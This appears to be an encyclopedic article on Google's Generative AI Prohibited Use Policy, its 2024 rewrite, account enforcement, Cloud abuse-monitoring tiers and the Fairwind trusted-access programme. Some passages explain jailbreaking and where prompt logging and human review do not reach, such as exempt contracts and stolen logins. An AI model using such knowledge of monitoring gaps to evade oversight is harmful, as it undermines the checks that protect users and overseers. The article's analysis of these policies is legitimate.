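# Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy

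## What the policy forbids and how the 2024 rewrite changed it

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy lists what people may not do with Gemini, the company's AI model and chatbot, or with the generative features in its other products. Google published the first version on 14 March 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Where Google Doesn't Let You Use Its Generative AI Features* (2023), and replaced it with a rewritten version on 17 December 2024. The rewritten version is about a page long, with twenty prohibitions in four groups and a closing sentence on exceptions. No later version seems to exist. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' online terms and compares the copies, last captured the page on 21 October 2026 and has recorded no change since its archive of the page began.

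### Rules for the user and rules for the model

Such a document is generally called an acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, defines it as a developer's policy on how people can or cannot use a foundation model. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. Libraries, schools and websites had acceptable use policies long before AI companies did. The policies are binding because developers write them into their terms of service or model licences, so a user who breaks the policy has broken the agreement. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers.

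Google's contract with its users is its general Terms of Service. Under the version that took effect on 30 July 2026 (Google, 2026), anyone who uses a Google service accepts the terms, whether or not they are signed in. They may use the service only as long as they follow the terms and the policies attached to it, including the Prohibited Use Policy. Google can suspend or delete an account for a material or repeated breach. Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* applies the policy to everyday products such as Maps, but most of the company's paid business products and developer interfaces have their own terms.

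The policy used to bind users less directly, through Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), which they accepted on top of the general terms. These additional terms also set a minimum age of 18 and forbade users to enter any names or phone numbers.

Developers also write what Klyman calls a model behavior policy, which covers what the model may produce, whereas an acceptable use policy covers what the user may do. A developer can apply these rules by training the model on human ratings until it tends to refuse certain requests, or by running a safety classifier, an automated system that labels prompts or outputs as likely violations and filters them. A model behavior policy usually restricts more than an acceptable use policy does. For instance, many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate something rude.

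Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists outputs that Gemini should not generate, including pornography, gratuitous gore and guides for building weapons. Axios covered the guidelines in July 2024 in *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot*. They apply to the model, while the Prohibited Use Policy applies to users, so one can be broken without the other. If a user asks in good faith whether a quack remedy works and Gemini wrongly says it does, the answer breaks the guideline on harmful factual inaccuracies, but the user has done nothing wrong. If a student hands in an essay by Gemini and claims that no AI was involved, the student has broken the Prohibited Use Policy, but the model has behaved as it should.

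The guidelines are also less firm than the policy. In the guidelines, Google concedes that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", because a language model's answers vary between requests. Google makes no such allowance for users in the policy. *Our approach to the Gemini app* blurs the distinction slightly by describing Gemini as aiming to align with the guidelines and as "governed by" the Prohibited Use Policy, although every prohibition in the policy is an instruction to the user.

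### The text in force

The first and longest group of prohibitions in Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) concerns dangerous or illegal activities. It covers content that facilitates terrorism, self-harm or non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude pictures of people who have not agreed to them), and instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances. It also covers violations of other people's rights, such as using their biometric data without legally required consent or tracking them without their consent. The rule on automated decisions, discussed later in this section, is also in this group. The wording is broadest for child sexual abuse. Google bans any content that "relates to" it, which, read literally, includes a leaflet on how to prevent abuse. For most other subjects, the content must facilitate the harm.

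The second group of prohibitions covers security. Users may not generate spam, phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money) or malware, and may not disrupt Google's infrastructure or anyone else's. They also may not get around safety filters, for example by manipulating the model into breaking Google's policies. Even attempting this is prohibited, whatever the user hopes to obtain.

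The third group covers hate speech, harassment, incitement to violence and sexually explicit content such as pornography. The fourth covers deception: fraud, impersonation of a living or dead person, false claims of expertise in fields like health or law, misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices, and passing off generated content as solely human work. All of these except fraud are prohibited only when done "in order to deceive", so a parody speech in a president's voice is not a breach if the author labels it as parody.

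The policy then allows Google to make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. An artistic reason can suffice alone, so PPC Land (2024), a marketing news site, described the clause too narrowly when it reported that exceptions apply only when the public benefit outweighs the risk. But the clause doesn't entitle users to an exception, and it includes no procedure for requesting one or standard for granting one.

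### The two versions compared

Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, published on the day of the rewrite, described the update as simpler language and better categories, and said it "does not introduce any new policies, nor change how we enforce them". Readers can check the claim that there are no new policies against the older text, which is still available as Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023). The rewrite only trimmed the wording of many lines, including those on extremism, violence, self-harm and tracking. The table lists the lines whose substance changed or might appear to have changed.

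| Subject | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | No line of its own | Explicit ban |
| Phishing and malware | Explicit ban | Explicit ban |
| Intellectual property | No line of its own | Part of a ban on violating others' rights |
| Unfair or adverse impacts on people | Ban, with emphasis on protected characteristics | No line |
| Insults | Ban on harassment or bullying that aims to insult | Separate item in the list |
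| False claims of expertise | Ban | Ban if made "in order to deceive" |
| Democratic processes and harmful health practices | Only the general ban on content intended to mislead | Own line, with "in order to deceive" |
| AI work presented as human | Ban on crediting a human, or on calling it original work, to deceive | Ban on crediting a human alone, to deceive |
| Automated decisions in sensitive fields | Ban | Ban only "without human supervision" |
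| Exceptions | Sexual content only | Whole policy |

Google offered two examples of what the new text makes explicit. One of them, phishing and malware, was already explicit in the 2023 policy. The other, non-consensual intimate imagery, is new to the wording but probably changes little in substance. The 2023 bans on sexually explicit content and harassment would already have applied to someone who used a Google tool to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. But the 2023 ban on sexual content exempted anything created for artistic purposes, so that person could have tried to defend the picture as art, and the new line removes that defence.

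The deletion is harder to explain as a mere tidying of language, though it does not strictly contradict the statement, because removing a rule does not introduce one. In 2023 Google forbade content that may have "unfair or adverse impacts on people", and it singled out harm connected with protected characteristics, presumably ones such as race and sex. Nothing in the 2024 text replaces this. The bans on hate speech and on breaking the law cover the worst cases, but a use that is lawful, free of hatred and still unfair to one group is no longer specifically prohibited. Dropping the line has some merit, because a rule that wide is hard to apply evenly. Even a scathing restaurant review has an adverse impact on the restaurant's owner. But Google gave no reason for the deletion, and its announcement does not mention it.

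In 2024, Google added the qualifier "in order to deceive" to the rule on false expertise and included it in the new rule on democratic processes and health. This changed less than it might appear, because the 2023 rules on impersonation and the origin of content already included the phrase, and the whole group opened with a ban on content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". A herbalist who sincerely overrates their own competence is now clearly outside the ban, and was arguably outside it before. The word "solely" in the rule on human authorship may matter more in practice. The older wording covered a writer who called a half-generated article human work in order to deceive an editor, while the newer wording applies only if the writer claims that no AI took part.

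The 2024 rewrite extended exceptions to every prohibition but left them to Google's discretion. The 2023 text had exceptions only for sexual content, but they were part of the definition, so sexual content made for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes did not count as a violation. A teacher of life drawing could rely on that, but now depends on Google's willingness to make an exception, or on the argument that a nude study is not sexually explicit. Google wrote in the announcement that it had "added language that allows for exceptions", which is hard to describe as anything other than a new policy. It also promised exceptions for journalistic uses, but the word "journalistic" does not appear in the clause, where the nearest term is "documentary".

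Google's Terms of Service now separately ban jailbreaking (wording a prompt to defeat a model's safeguards) and exempt only Google's own safety and bug testing programmes. An academic who jailbreaks Gemini for a study could therefore claim the policy's scientific exception and still breach the terms.

### A lender that lets Gemini refuse loans

Press reports disagreed mainly about automated decisions. In *Google relaxes AI usage rules*, Crowley (2024) reported that customers could now use the company's AI to make decisions in fields such as healthcare and employment, provided that humans supervised it. PPC Land and Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* both followed Google in presenting the rewrite as a clarification. Google's position that it had introduced no new policies implies that supervised decisions were already acceptable.

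Suppose a lender feeds loan applications to Gemini and sends out the refusals it returns without any employee reading them.

Under the 2023 text the lender is in breach. Google banned "making automated decisions" in domains that affect people's rights or well-being, and finance was its first example. The ban covered approvals as well as refusals, and the text did not mention supervision, so it is unclear whether hiring a supervisor would have made the lender compliant. The ban's placement weakens this reading. Google listed it under content intended to mislead, where an honest loan refusal hardly belongs, so a lender's lawyer might have argued that it covered only deceptive decisions. The placement was probably a drafting mistake, and in the rewrite Google moved the ban to the group on dangerous and illegal activities.

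The same lender also breaches the 2024 text, but it now has ways to avoid a breach. The ban covers only decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights", so the lender may use Gemini to approve loans, and may use it to refuse them if there is human supervision. The lender could also try to argue that a refusal harms an applicant's well-being but not their rights, since the text no longer mentions "well-being" and few people have a right to a loan. That argument is weak because Google lists finance among the high-risk domains.

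Whether the use is allowed then depends on what supervision means, which Google does not define. It could mean that a loan officer reads each file, treats Gemini's output as advice and makes the decision personally. It could also mean that an officer clicks through several hundred refusals a day, or that a manager checks a sample once a month, after the letters have gone out. The policy does not require the supervisor to see a case before the applicant hears the result, to have the power to reverse it, or to understand why Gemini refused the application.

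Google's best argument is that the word "automated" already implied that no human made the decision. An officer who reads the file and decides has not made an automated decision, so that lender was as free in 2023 as it is now. The argument does not work for the monthly sample, where Gemini makes the decisions and a person monitors the process. That is automated decision-making in the ordinary sense, which the 2023 wording prohibited and the 2024 wording permits if sampling counts as supervision. Crowley therefore seems right about the text in these cases. Google may still be right about its practice, since it could have tolerated supervised decisions from the start, but the wording cannot show whether it did.

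Crowley described human supervision as Google's way of mitigating bias, but Google's announcement doesn't give that reason. If Gemini turned down applicants from one ethnic group more often than others with the same finances, the 2023 text's line on unfair impacts, since deleted, gave a second ground for objecting, whether or not anyone was supervising. Under the 2024 text, the objection has to rest on discrimination law or the applicants' legal rights. The lender would also face a warning in the general terms, in capital letters, not to rely on the services for financial advice unless a product's own terms allow it. A real lender would more likely buy Gemini under a business contract, where different terms apply.

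### How clear the speech rules are

Another complaint about both versions is that users cannot tell exactly what some of the rules forbid. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has made this complaint in two reports. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) assessed the policies of six chatbots, as they stood on 8 January 2024, against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the United Nations treaty that protects free expression. Article 19 requires a restriction on speech to be precise enough that people can adjust their conduct to it. For hate speech, the report applied four questions that the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression had encouraged companies to consider: which groups the rule protects, why the company restricts the speech, what type of hate the rule covers,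 and whether any users are exempt.

Google's rule at the time, which banned content that "promotes or encourages hatred", answered none of them. Its rule on misleading content did not define misinformation or explain the harm at stake. The other five companies did equally badly on all these points, so the criticism applies to the industry more than to Google.

The rewrite did little to address this objection. The line on hate is now "Hatred or hate speech", which is shorter but no clearer. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) repeated the exercise with eight companies and again answered "no" to all four questions for Google, though they credited it with a rough definition of misinformation. The objection applies even more strongly to the ban on "the insulting of others". The 2023 policy mentioned insult only as a possible aim of harassment. It is now a separate item, which, read literally,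 covers a user who asks Gemini for a rude limerick about a senator.

Google would presumably point to its exceptions clause, and none of the other companies with a hate-speech rule in the 2025 comparison had anything like it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues judged the clause insufficient because it is broad and Google does not explain how it evaluates exceptions. By the test they apply, that conclusion is correct. A historian who collects wartime propaganda can cite the clause if Google objects, which helps, but cannot know beforehand whether Google will grant an exception.

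How much this matters is less certain, because both reports concede that the treaty does not bind private companies and that a chatbot, unlike a social network, does not automatically publish what it writes. An exact list of forbidden insults also has a drawback, since it shows abusers how to stay just within the rules.

The reports' experiments also suggest that the policy's wording has little to do with what Gemini will write. In January 2024 Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave each chatbot 28 lawful but contentious prompts, on subjects such as abortion and transgender athletes, and Gemini complied in 46% of cases. It complied much more often when asked to set out the arguments for a view (70%) than when asked for a Facebook post promoting one (33%). In the late summer of 2025 the think tank gave 64 prompts to a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied with 91%. The prompts differed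 and the researchers submitted each only once, so the comparison is rough. Still, compliance rose by this much while the hate-speech rule stayed as vague as before. In the meantime Google had worked on getting its models to refuse fewer harmless requests, which depends on model behaviour rules and training.

The vague terms therefore matter most when Google applies the policy to a person's account. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives five examples of the misuse Google looks for, including scams and attempts to circumvent safety protections. Hate speech and insults are not on the list, but these are only examples.

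## How Google finds violations and suspends users

Google's description of how it looks for violations, and the penalties for them, depend on whether a person types a prompt into the Gemini app or a developer's software sends it through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use to send requests to a model. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page for API developers lists hate speech first among the violations that automated systems scan for, followed by harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The help page for ordinary users doesn't include hate speech among its examples.

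### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

In the Gemini app, Google uses automated systems and human review to detect activity that suggests misuse. It doesn't explain how it divides the work between them, or whether a person reviews every case before it confirms a violation. After confirming a violation, Google notifies the user in the app, by email, or both. If a user repeatedly violates the policy, Google may restrict their Google account, their access to generative AI products, or both. The restriction notice includes a link to appeal.

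Google does not state how many violations count as repeated, how long a restriction lasts or how soon it will answer an appeal. The Terms of Service also allow harsher action than the process on the help page, because a user can lose their account for a single material breach.

According to the more detailed API page, Google keeps prompts, the context sent with them and Gemini's answers for 55 days to detect violations. As Google describes it, this applies to all prompts, whether or not they look suspicious. For example, a pupil might type an abusive message about a classmate into a company's homework app that runs on the Gemini API. The app sends Gemini the message with some context, such as the pupil's earlier questions. If this happens on 1 March, Google keeps the message, the context and Gemini's answer until 25 April.

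If a safety filter flags the message, an authorised Google employee may read it and confirm or correct the label, following guidelines Google set in advance. If the company's project (the unit that groups its API requests) consistently shows suspicious activity, Google may pass the whole project to its staff for review. The company therefore bears the risk of what its pupils type, even if it did not want them to type it.

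Only authorised Google employees can read the data logged for abuse monitoring, and only through an internal review platform. Google uses this data solely to enforce its policies and does not train or fine-tune any AI model on it. Google doesn't state whether it keeps flagged material for longer than 55 days when a developer appeals.

If Google concludes that the homework app breaks its rules, it may begin by emailing the company to ask what the app is for and how the company could make it comply. A developer with an unusual but defensible use, such as a searchable archive of wartime propaganda, would presumably argue for an exception then. Google may also temporarily limit or suspend the company's use of the API. As a last resort, and for serious violations, it may permanently close the company's access to "the Gemini API and other Google services". Google provides an appeal link when it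 contacts a developer about a suspension or closure, but mentions none for a usage limit.

Scanning works much better for some prohibitions than others. A request for malware or pornography is visible in the prompt, and the result in the output. But many of the rules on deception depend on what the user does afterwards. A student who asks for an essay on the French Revolution types the same words whether they plan to study it or hand it in as their own. The lender discussed earlier, which sends out Gemini's loan refusals unread, would be just as hard to catch, because Google could see the applications and the refusals but not whether a loan officer had read them. To catch violations like these, Google would usually need a complaint or other evidence from outside the conversation.

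### Hackers and propagandists

Google has disclosed more about professional attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a series of reports on hackers, criminals and influence operators who misuse Gemini or other companies' AI models. The newest edition appeared on 16 November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the edition's main finding was an operation in which AI handled every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

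Otto does not name Gemini among the models involved or mention any disabled accounts. The attackers used leading commercial-grade models together with language models that they hosted locally. Suspension has limited effect in such cases, because Google cannot cut off a model that runs on the attacker's own machine.

The 11 May 2026 edition contains more about Gemini itself. In it, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a hacking group that used Gemini to research weaknesses in devices, a group linked to China that used it to write software faster, and Android spyware that sent requests to the Gemini API. Influence operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political satire and propaganda. Google saw their requests but had not found the resulting material in circulation, and it judged that AI had given them no breakthrough.

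Google responded by disabling accounts and, in the Android case, "the assets associated with this activity", which may include API access as well as accounts. In a post announcing the May edition, Google said it limits misuse through account closures, classifiers and protections within the model. It responded similarly to the September edition's findings, disrupting several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. That edition included an espionage group linked to China that had tried to use Gemini to design an automated hacking tool.

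Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May that Google uses what it learns from these cases in product development, which can lead to changes in both the classifiers and the models. This is a little hard to reconcile with the promise on the API page not to train any AI model on logged data, since a classifier is usually an AI model too. Google can keep the promise if its analysts work out what an attacker was doing and then write new training examples, but it has not said whether they do this.

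The May edition does not include the number of accounts Google disabled, how long the attackers had used Gemini before Google stopped them, or whether anyone appealed. Neither Mitchell nor Otto reports a number of disabled accounts for the later editions. The group does publish other figures. In November it reported that attackers had exploited 22 previously unknown software flaws in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

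The number of disabled accounts might be misleading. Some attackers register accounts automatically and in bulk, or pool many of them, so losing one barely affects them. Ten thousand disabled accounts could belong to ten thousand people or to one group. A better measure would be how many separate operations Google stopped and how many of them returned under new names.

Other attackers use stolen accounts. Mitchell reported that underground demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had risen sharply, and that average prices had more than doubled during 2026. An account that asks Gemini for malware may belong to someone who knows nothing about the request. Disabling the account stops the thief from using it but also locks out the owner. Systems that detect hijacked accounts are meant to resolve this by catching the thief early, but they also make mistakes.

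### The suspension of 28 November 2026

One such mistake became a public controversy when a developer who posts as Noah published a screenshot of his disabled Google account on 28 November 2026. Millions of people saw it. Sharma (2026) reconstructed the events in *A Google account ban just went viral*. Noah wanted to use Antigravity, Google's app in which AI agents write software. The app required an identity check before he could use its models, and Google disabled his account while he was trying to complete it. It was a secondary account, and Google restored it within a day.

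By then many developers had concluded that they could lose their email and photos by subscribing to Gemini. Some suggested opening a disposable Google account before trying a new Gemini model. A second complaint, unrelated to AI, added to the alarm. The developer Ed Andersen wrote that trying to pay for fried chicken with an Android phone had frozen his Google payments account, which stopped his advertising and YouTube income. Andersen argued that Google should block only the service where a problem arises.

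In a statement on 30 November, Google called Noah's suspension "a mistake on our part" and denied that it was related to AI use. It blamed automated systems that look for hijacking and abuse. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the same explanation, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). The denial is credible, mainly because Noah came to agree with it. He wrote that the account had been inactive for some time and that activating a gift connected with a trial had probably set off the fraud checks.

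Google also described such errors as rare, but even rare errors can affect many people. If Google had a billion accounts and wrongly disabled one in a million each year, a thousand people would lose access. Noah had a large audience and a public promise of help from Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Sharma points out that most people who lose access have only the appeal form. Google's main remedy was to expand verification by text message from 1 December, so that more users can unlock their accounts without waiting for a review. It also promised to work on reducing errors.

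Google said that when users of Gemini or Antigravity break the rules, its standard approach is to warn them first and then disable only that service, not the rest of their Google account.

Google's own pages allow more than that. Under the July 2026 wording of the help page, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on "your Google account". Under the February 2026 wording of the API page, a developer who commits a serious violation may lose access to other Google services as well as the API. Both wordings predate the statement, so they show what powers Google had reserved before the controversy but do not establish what it has promised since.

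The statement describes what Google normally does and the pages describe what it may do, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Google has a reasonable case for keeping the wider power, because if someone writes scam letters with Gemini and sends them from Gmail, disabling Gemini alone leaves the scam running. But Google has not said which violations would justify disabling more than Gemini. A user who breaks the vague ban on insults is surely at little risk of losing their email, but they have to infer this from Google's account of its usual practice, which it gave on social media and can change without amending any contract.

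Google did amend the contract for Antigravity. Sharma's *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (2026) compares the old and new terms. The old terms let Google suspend or terminate a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". (Gemini CLI is a Gemini tool that developers run from the command line.) Under the new terms, which Google announced around 1 December, a violation may lead to suspension from Antigravity, which the user can appeal. Google adds: "This will have no impact on your broader Google account."

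The revision also clarified part of what counts as a violation. Google could previously suspend people for using an Antigravity login through other companies' coding tools, but developers couldn't tell from the old terms which combinations Google tolerated. The new terms explicitly allow several of these uses, including running Antigravity as a subordinate agent inside another coding tool. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity at Google, acknowledged that users had found the earlier terms confusing.

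The new clause is a firmer commitment than the statement, but narrower. It covers only Antigravity, so it doesn't protect someone who uses only the Gemini app or the API. It also limits the penalty for violations, but Noah had committed none, so the hijacking checks could still have locked him out if the clause had been in force in November.

Read literally, the clause also protects serious offenders. A criminal who wrote malware with Antigravity could cite it and demand to keep the Gmail account they used to send the malware. Google would probably answer that sending malware breaks the general Terms of Service regardless of which tool produced it. That answer is less convincing if the user's only misconduct took place within Antigravity, and that user could reasonably argue that Google had promised to leave the rest of the account alone.

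### What outsiders can know about enforcement

A single suspension cannot show how Google treats users in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each covering a particular piece of information that a company might make public. Two of the indicators cover how a company enforces its acceptable use policy and how often it does so.

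The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their practices. Seven did, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. Google reported on Gemini 2.5 as its flagship model, according to Stanford CRFM (2025), the centre that hosts the index. For six others, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves. An AI agent helped them search, and people checked what it found. The researchers then scored the companies and gave them a chance to clarify their practices.

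One of the researchers had a potential conflict of interest. Klyman, whose 2024 study of acceptable use policies supplied the definition used earlier, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalized all the scores before then and that another lead researcher independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the companies averaged about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Google lost six points and was in a middle group of seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, that averaged 36. The index cautions that the researchers had made several indicators stricter, which may explain part of the fall. The totals are also a poor guide to enforcement, because a company can earn points for disclosing its water use or its protection of whistleblowers while revealing nothing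 about the users it suspends.

Google's help page and API page describe the enforcement process but give no figures for flagged prompts, restricted accounts or successful appeals.

Google has a legitimate reason to keep some details private. If it revealed how many suspicious prompts trigger a review, attackers could stay just below that number. Publishing annual totals carries much less risk, because an attacker would learn little from knowing that Google suspended, say, 40,000 users the previous year. Outsiders would also learn little from the total alone, because a rise could mean that misuse had increased, detection had improved or Google had begun to suspend more innocent people.

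Knowing how many suspensions users appealed, and how many of those appeals succeeded, would help to distinguish these explanations. If Google reversed half of the suspensions that users appealed, its detection would look careless. Reversing only one in a hundred would suggest either that its detection was accurate or that Google rarely admitted mistakes on appeal. Someone outside Google would have to examine a sample of the cases to determine which.

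## How the rules differ for business customers, vetted security teams and downloadable models

Companies often buy Gemini for their staff or their own products through Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and software. Google Cloud enforces the Prohibited Use Policy along with its own Acceptable Use Policy, which covers cloud services generally. How closely it monitors customers depends on their contracts and the models they use.

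### Two banks send the same prompt

Suppose a bank employee uses an ordinary Gemini model through Google Cloud and asks it for an email that appears to come from the chief executive and persuades staff to enter their passwords on a linked page. Phishing is a prohibited use, and the wording of the request doesn't show whether the employee is preparing a training exercise or a theft.

The first bank accepted Google Cloud's standard online terms. According to Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page as of 23 November 2026, automated safety classifiers check for suspicious activity. If any activity needs further investigation, Google may store the bank's prompt for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read it and ask the bank for an explanation. As with the Gemini API, Google may use the stored prompt only to enforce its policies. The prompt stays in the region the bank chose for its data, but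 the bank's own encryption keys do not protect it.

If the bank doesn't deal with the problem, or the abuse is severe or repeated, Google may cut off its access to the AI platform or to Google Cloud services more widely. For a bank that runs its website on Google Cloud, losing those wider services would be much worse than losing Gemini.

The second bank signed a Cloud Master Agreement, which replaces the online terms. By default, Google does not log this bank's prompts for abuse monitoring, so Google's staff have no stored prompts to read. The prohibitions still apply, so a thief at the second bank breaks the same rule as a thief at the first, but Google would probably hear about it only from a victim or the bank. Google does not state whether the classifiers still run on prompts from customers exempt from this monitoring.

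Google gives no reason for the exemption, but two seem plausible. A bank or hospital may have legal duties of confidentiality that make it unwilling to let a supplier's staff read its prompts. Google also knows who these customers are and can hold them to a signed contract. This is reasonable protection against a company deliberately misusing Gemini, but poor protection against a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen login, since neither has much to lose if the company's contract ends. Criminals already trade in Gemini logins, and they would presumably pay more for one that leaves no log.

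Google has tightened monitoring of customers on its online terms over the past two years. It added the section that allows prompt logging, "Generative AI Safety and Abuse", on 17 October 2024, according to Google Cloud's summary of changes to its terms. In July 2025 Google kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days, and in September 2025 it still exempted customers on the online terms who paid by invoice. By August 2026 it had raised the limit to 90 days and removed that exemption, though it still offered a form for requesting an opt-out. The November version of the page has no form and doesn't explain what happens to opt-outs Google had already approved. A medium-sized company that pays by invoice could therefore have gone from exempt to monitored in under a year without signing anything new. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement kept their exemption.

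### Closer monitoring for some models

Google Cloud has separate logging rules for two groups of models. One, "Google Frontier Models", contains only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version for security work. The other, "Advanced AI", consists of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and of GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Recent versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet are included only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's programme for verified security users.

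| | Ordinary Gemini models | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | "Advanced AI" models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google may store | Prompts, after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Prompts and responses | All prompts and responses |
| Longest storage | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Where | Region the customer chose | Inside the customer's environment | Outside the customer's account, in the region it chose |
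| Who may read it under the online terms | Authorised Google employees | Authorised Google employees, for flagged prompts | Authorised staff, where necessary |
| Who may read it under a Cloud Master Agreement | Nobody at Google, by default | Nobody at Google, by default | Apparently the same staff, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing |

Google's automated checks on the Argon logs include turning the text into "anonymized shingles". In computing, shingles are short overlapping pieces of text that software can compare to find similar passages. Google could presumably use them to detect repeated attack requests of the same kind without anyone reading the requests. For customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, the checks stay automated because the terms for these models give Google no right to human review. Google says this meets its standards for zero data retention, but it uses the phrase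 loosely, since the logs exist for up to 30 days, even if they sit in the customer's own environment.

Before using an Advanced AI model, a customer has to accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project. The addendum amends the customer's existing agreement with Google and overrides it where the two conflict. It doesn't exclude Cloud Master Agreements, so the second bank would apparently lose its exemption if its employee sent the phishing request to Claude Fable. Google would store both the request and the answer, whether or not a classifier had flagged them. Google's staff could then read them to check for violations of the Prohibited Use Policy and other rules.

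The model's developer may also see the exchange. Anthropic requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 on Google Cloud to share this data with it for abuse monitoring. Some developers offer zero data retention for particular models, but customers need the developer's approval.

The public version of Gemini 4 Argon is in neither group, so Google Cloud seems to treat it as an ordinary Gemini model. If the second bank's employee sent the request to that model, Google would keep no log by default. A difference in danger doesn't seem to justify this gap in logging, because a convincing phishing email does the same damage whichever model wrote it. Anthropic's own conditions explain at least part of the gap. Google also keeps logs for a shorter time under the closer monitoring. If a fraud came to light after six weeks, Google might still have the first bank's flagged prompt to Gemini,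 but it would already have deleted an equivalent prompt to Claude Fable.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the Fairwind Program

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Outside the company, only members of its Fairwind Program could use it at first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google held it back from the public to avoid misuse by hackers, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (eNCA, 2026). Google planned to give the members and its own teams a version without the guardrails against cyber misuse (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

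Giving vetted users a model with fewer safeguards is known as trusted access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) classes Fairwind as trusted access and lists it among the model's safety measures, alongside training and account enforcement. Google had taken a similar approach in July 2026, when it restricted an earlier security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Quartz (2026) quoted two Google security leaders, who cited the "dual-use nature of this technology". A model that helps defenders find flaws to repair can also help attackers find those flaws and break in.

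The programme opened on 2 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, wrote that access would go first to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and technology platforms that many other companies depend on. Flynn put the number of partners at more than 650. They include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

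An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team, and Google checks its security history and record of ethical conduct. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists the conditions for admitted organisations. Only internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) may use the models. Each person needs an individual, phishing-resistant login. The organisation must track who uses the models and how, and may not share or resell its access. Permitted work includes authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research.

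A hospital's security team might find a flaw in the patient-record system and want to know whether an intruder could use it. The quickest test is to write a working attack and try it. A public Gemini model may refuse to help, and rewording the request to get past the safety filters would itself break the Prohibited Use Policy. The policy's exceptions clause gives the team no assurance in advance. If the hospital belongs to Fairwind, the team has permission for authorised threat simulation before it starts, and access to a model that is much less likely to refuse.

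The Prohibited Use Policy still applies to the hospital. Google Cloud lists it among the rules it checks when monitoring Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), presumably the version Fairwind members use. So Google has relaxed the model's restrictions but still holds users to the policy, and whether the malware ban applies now depends on the purpose of the code. The hospital may run attack code against its own system, but an employee who uses the same code on another hospital violates the policy. Google does not explain whether it regards Fairwind as an exception under the policy or as a separate contract that overrides part of it.

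The hospital is mostly responsible for distinguishing the two uses. Google vets the organisation, but the organisation chooses which employees get access and has to monitor what they do. If the hospital has a Cloud Master Agreement, Google's staff have no default right to read the logs, even though this version of Argon has the fewest safeguards. Automated checks may still catch a pattern of abuse, but they would have more trouble with a single attack that looks like an authorised test, because the difference is whose computers the code reaches.

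Fairwind also leaves out some defenders. Google vets organisations and gives access to their internal teams, so an independent researcher who looks for flaws in free software has to use the public model with its guardrails. That researcher may do as much for public security as a bank's own staff. Google can reasonably argue that an individual is harder to check and easier to impersonate than a telephone company.

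It is unclear how much members gained from early access. According to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October, giving members a 13-day head start. That could be enough time to find many flaws, and Google advertises that its tools can produce a tested repair in minutes, but installing the repair on every affected machine can take much longer. Zorz reported that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it. Members may have kept an advantage after 13 October, because Google had planned to give the version without cyber guardrails only to them and its own teams.

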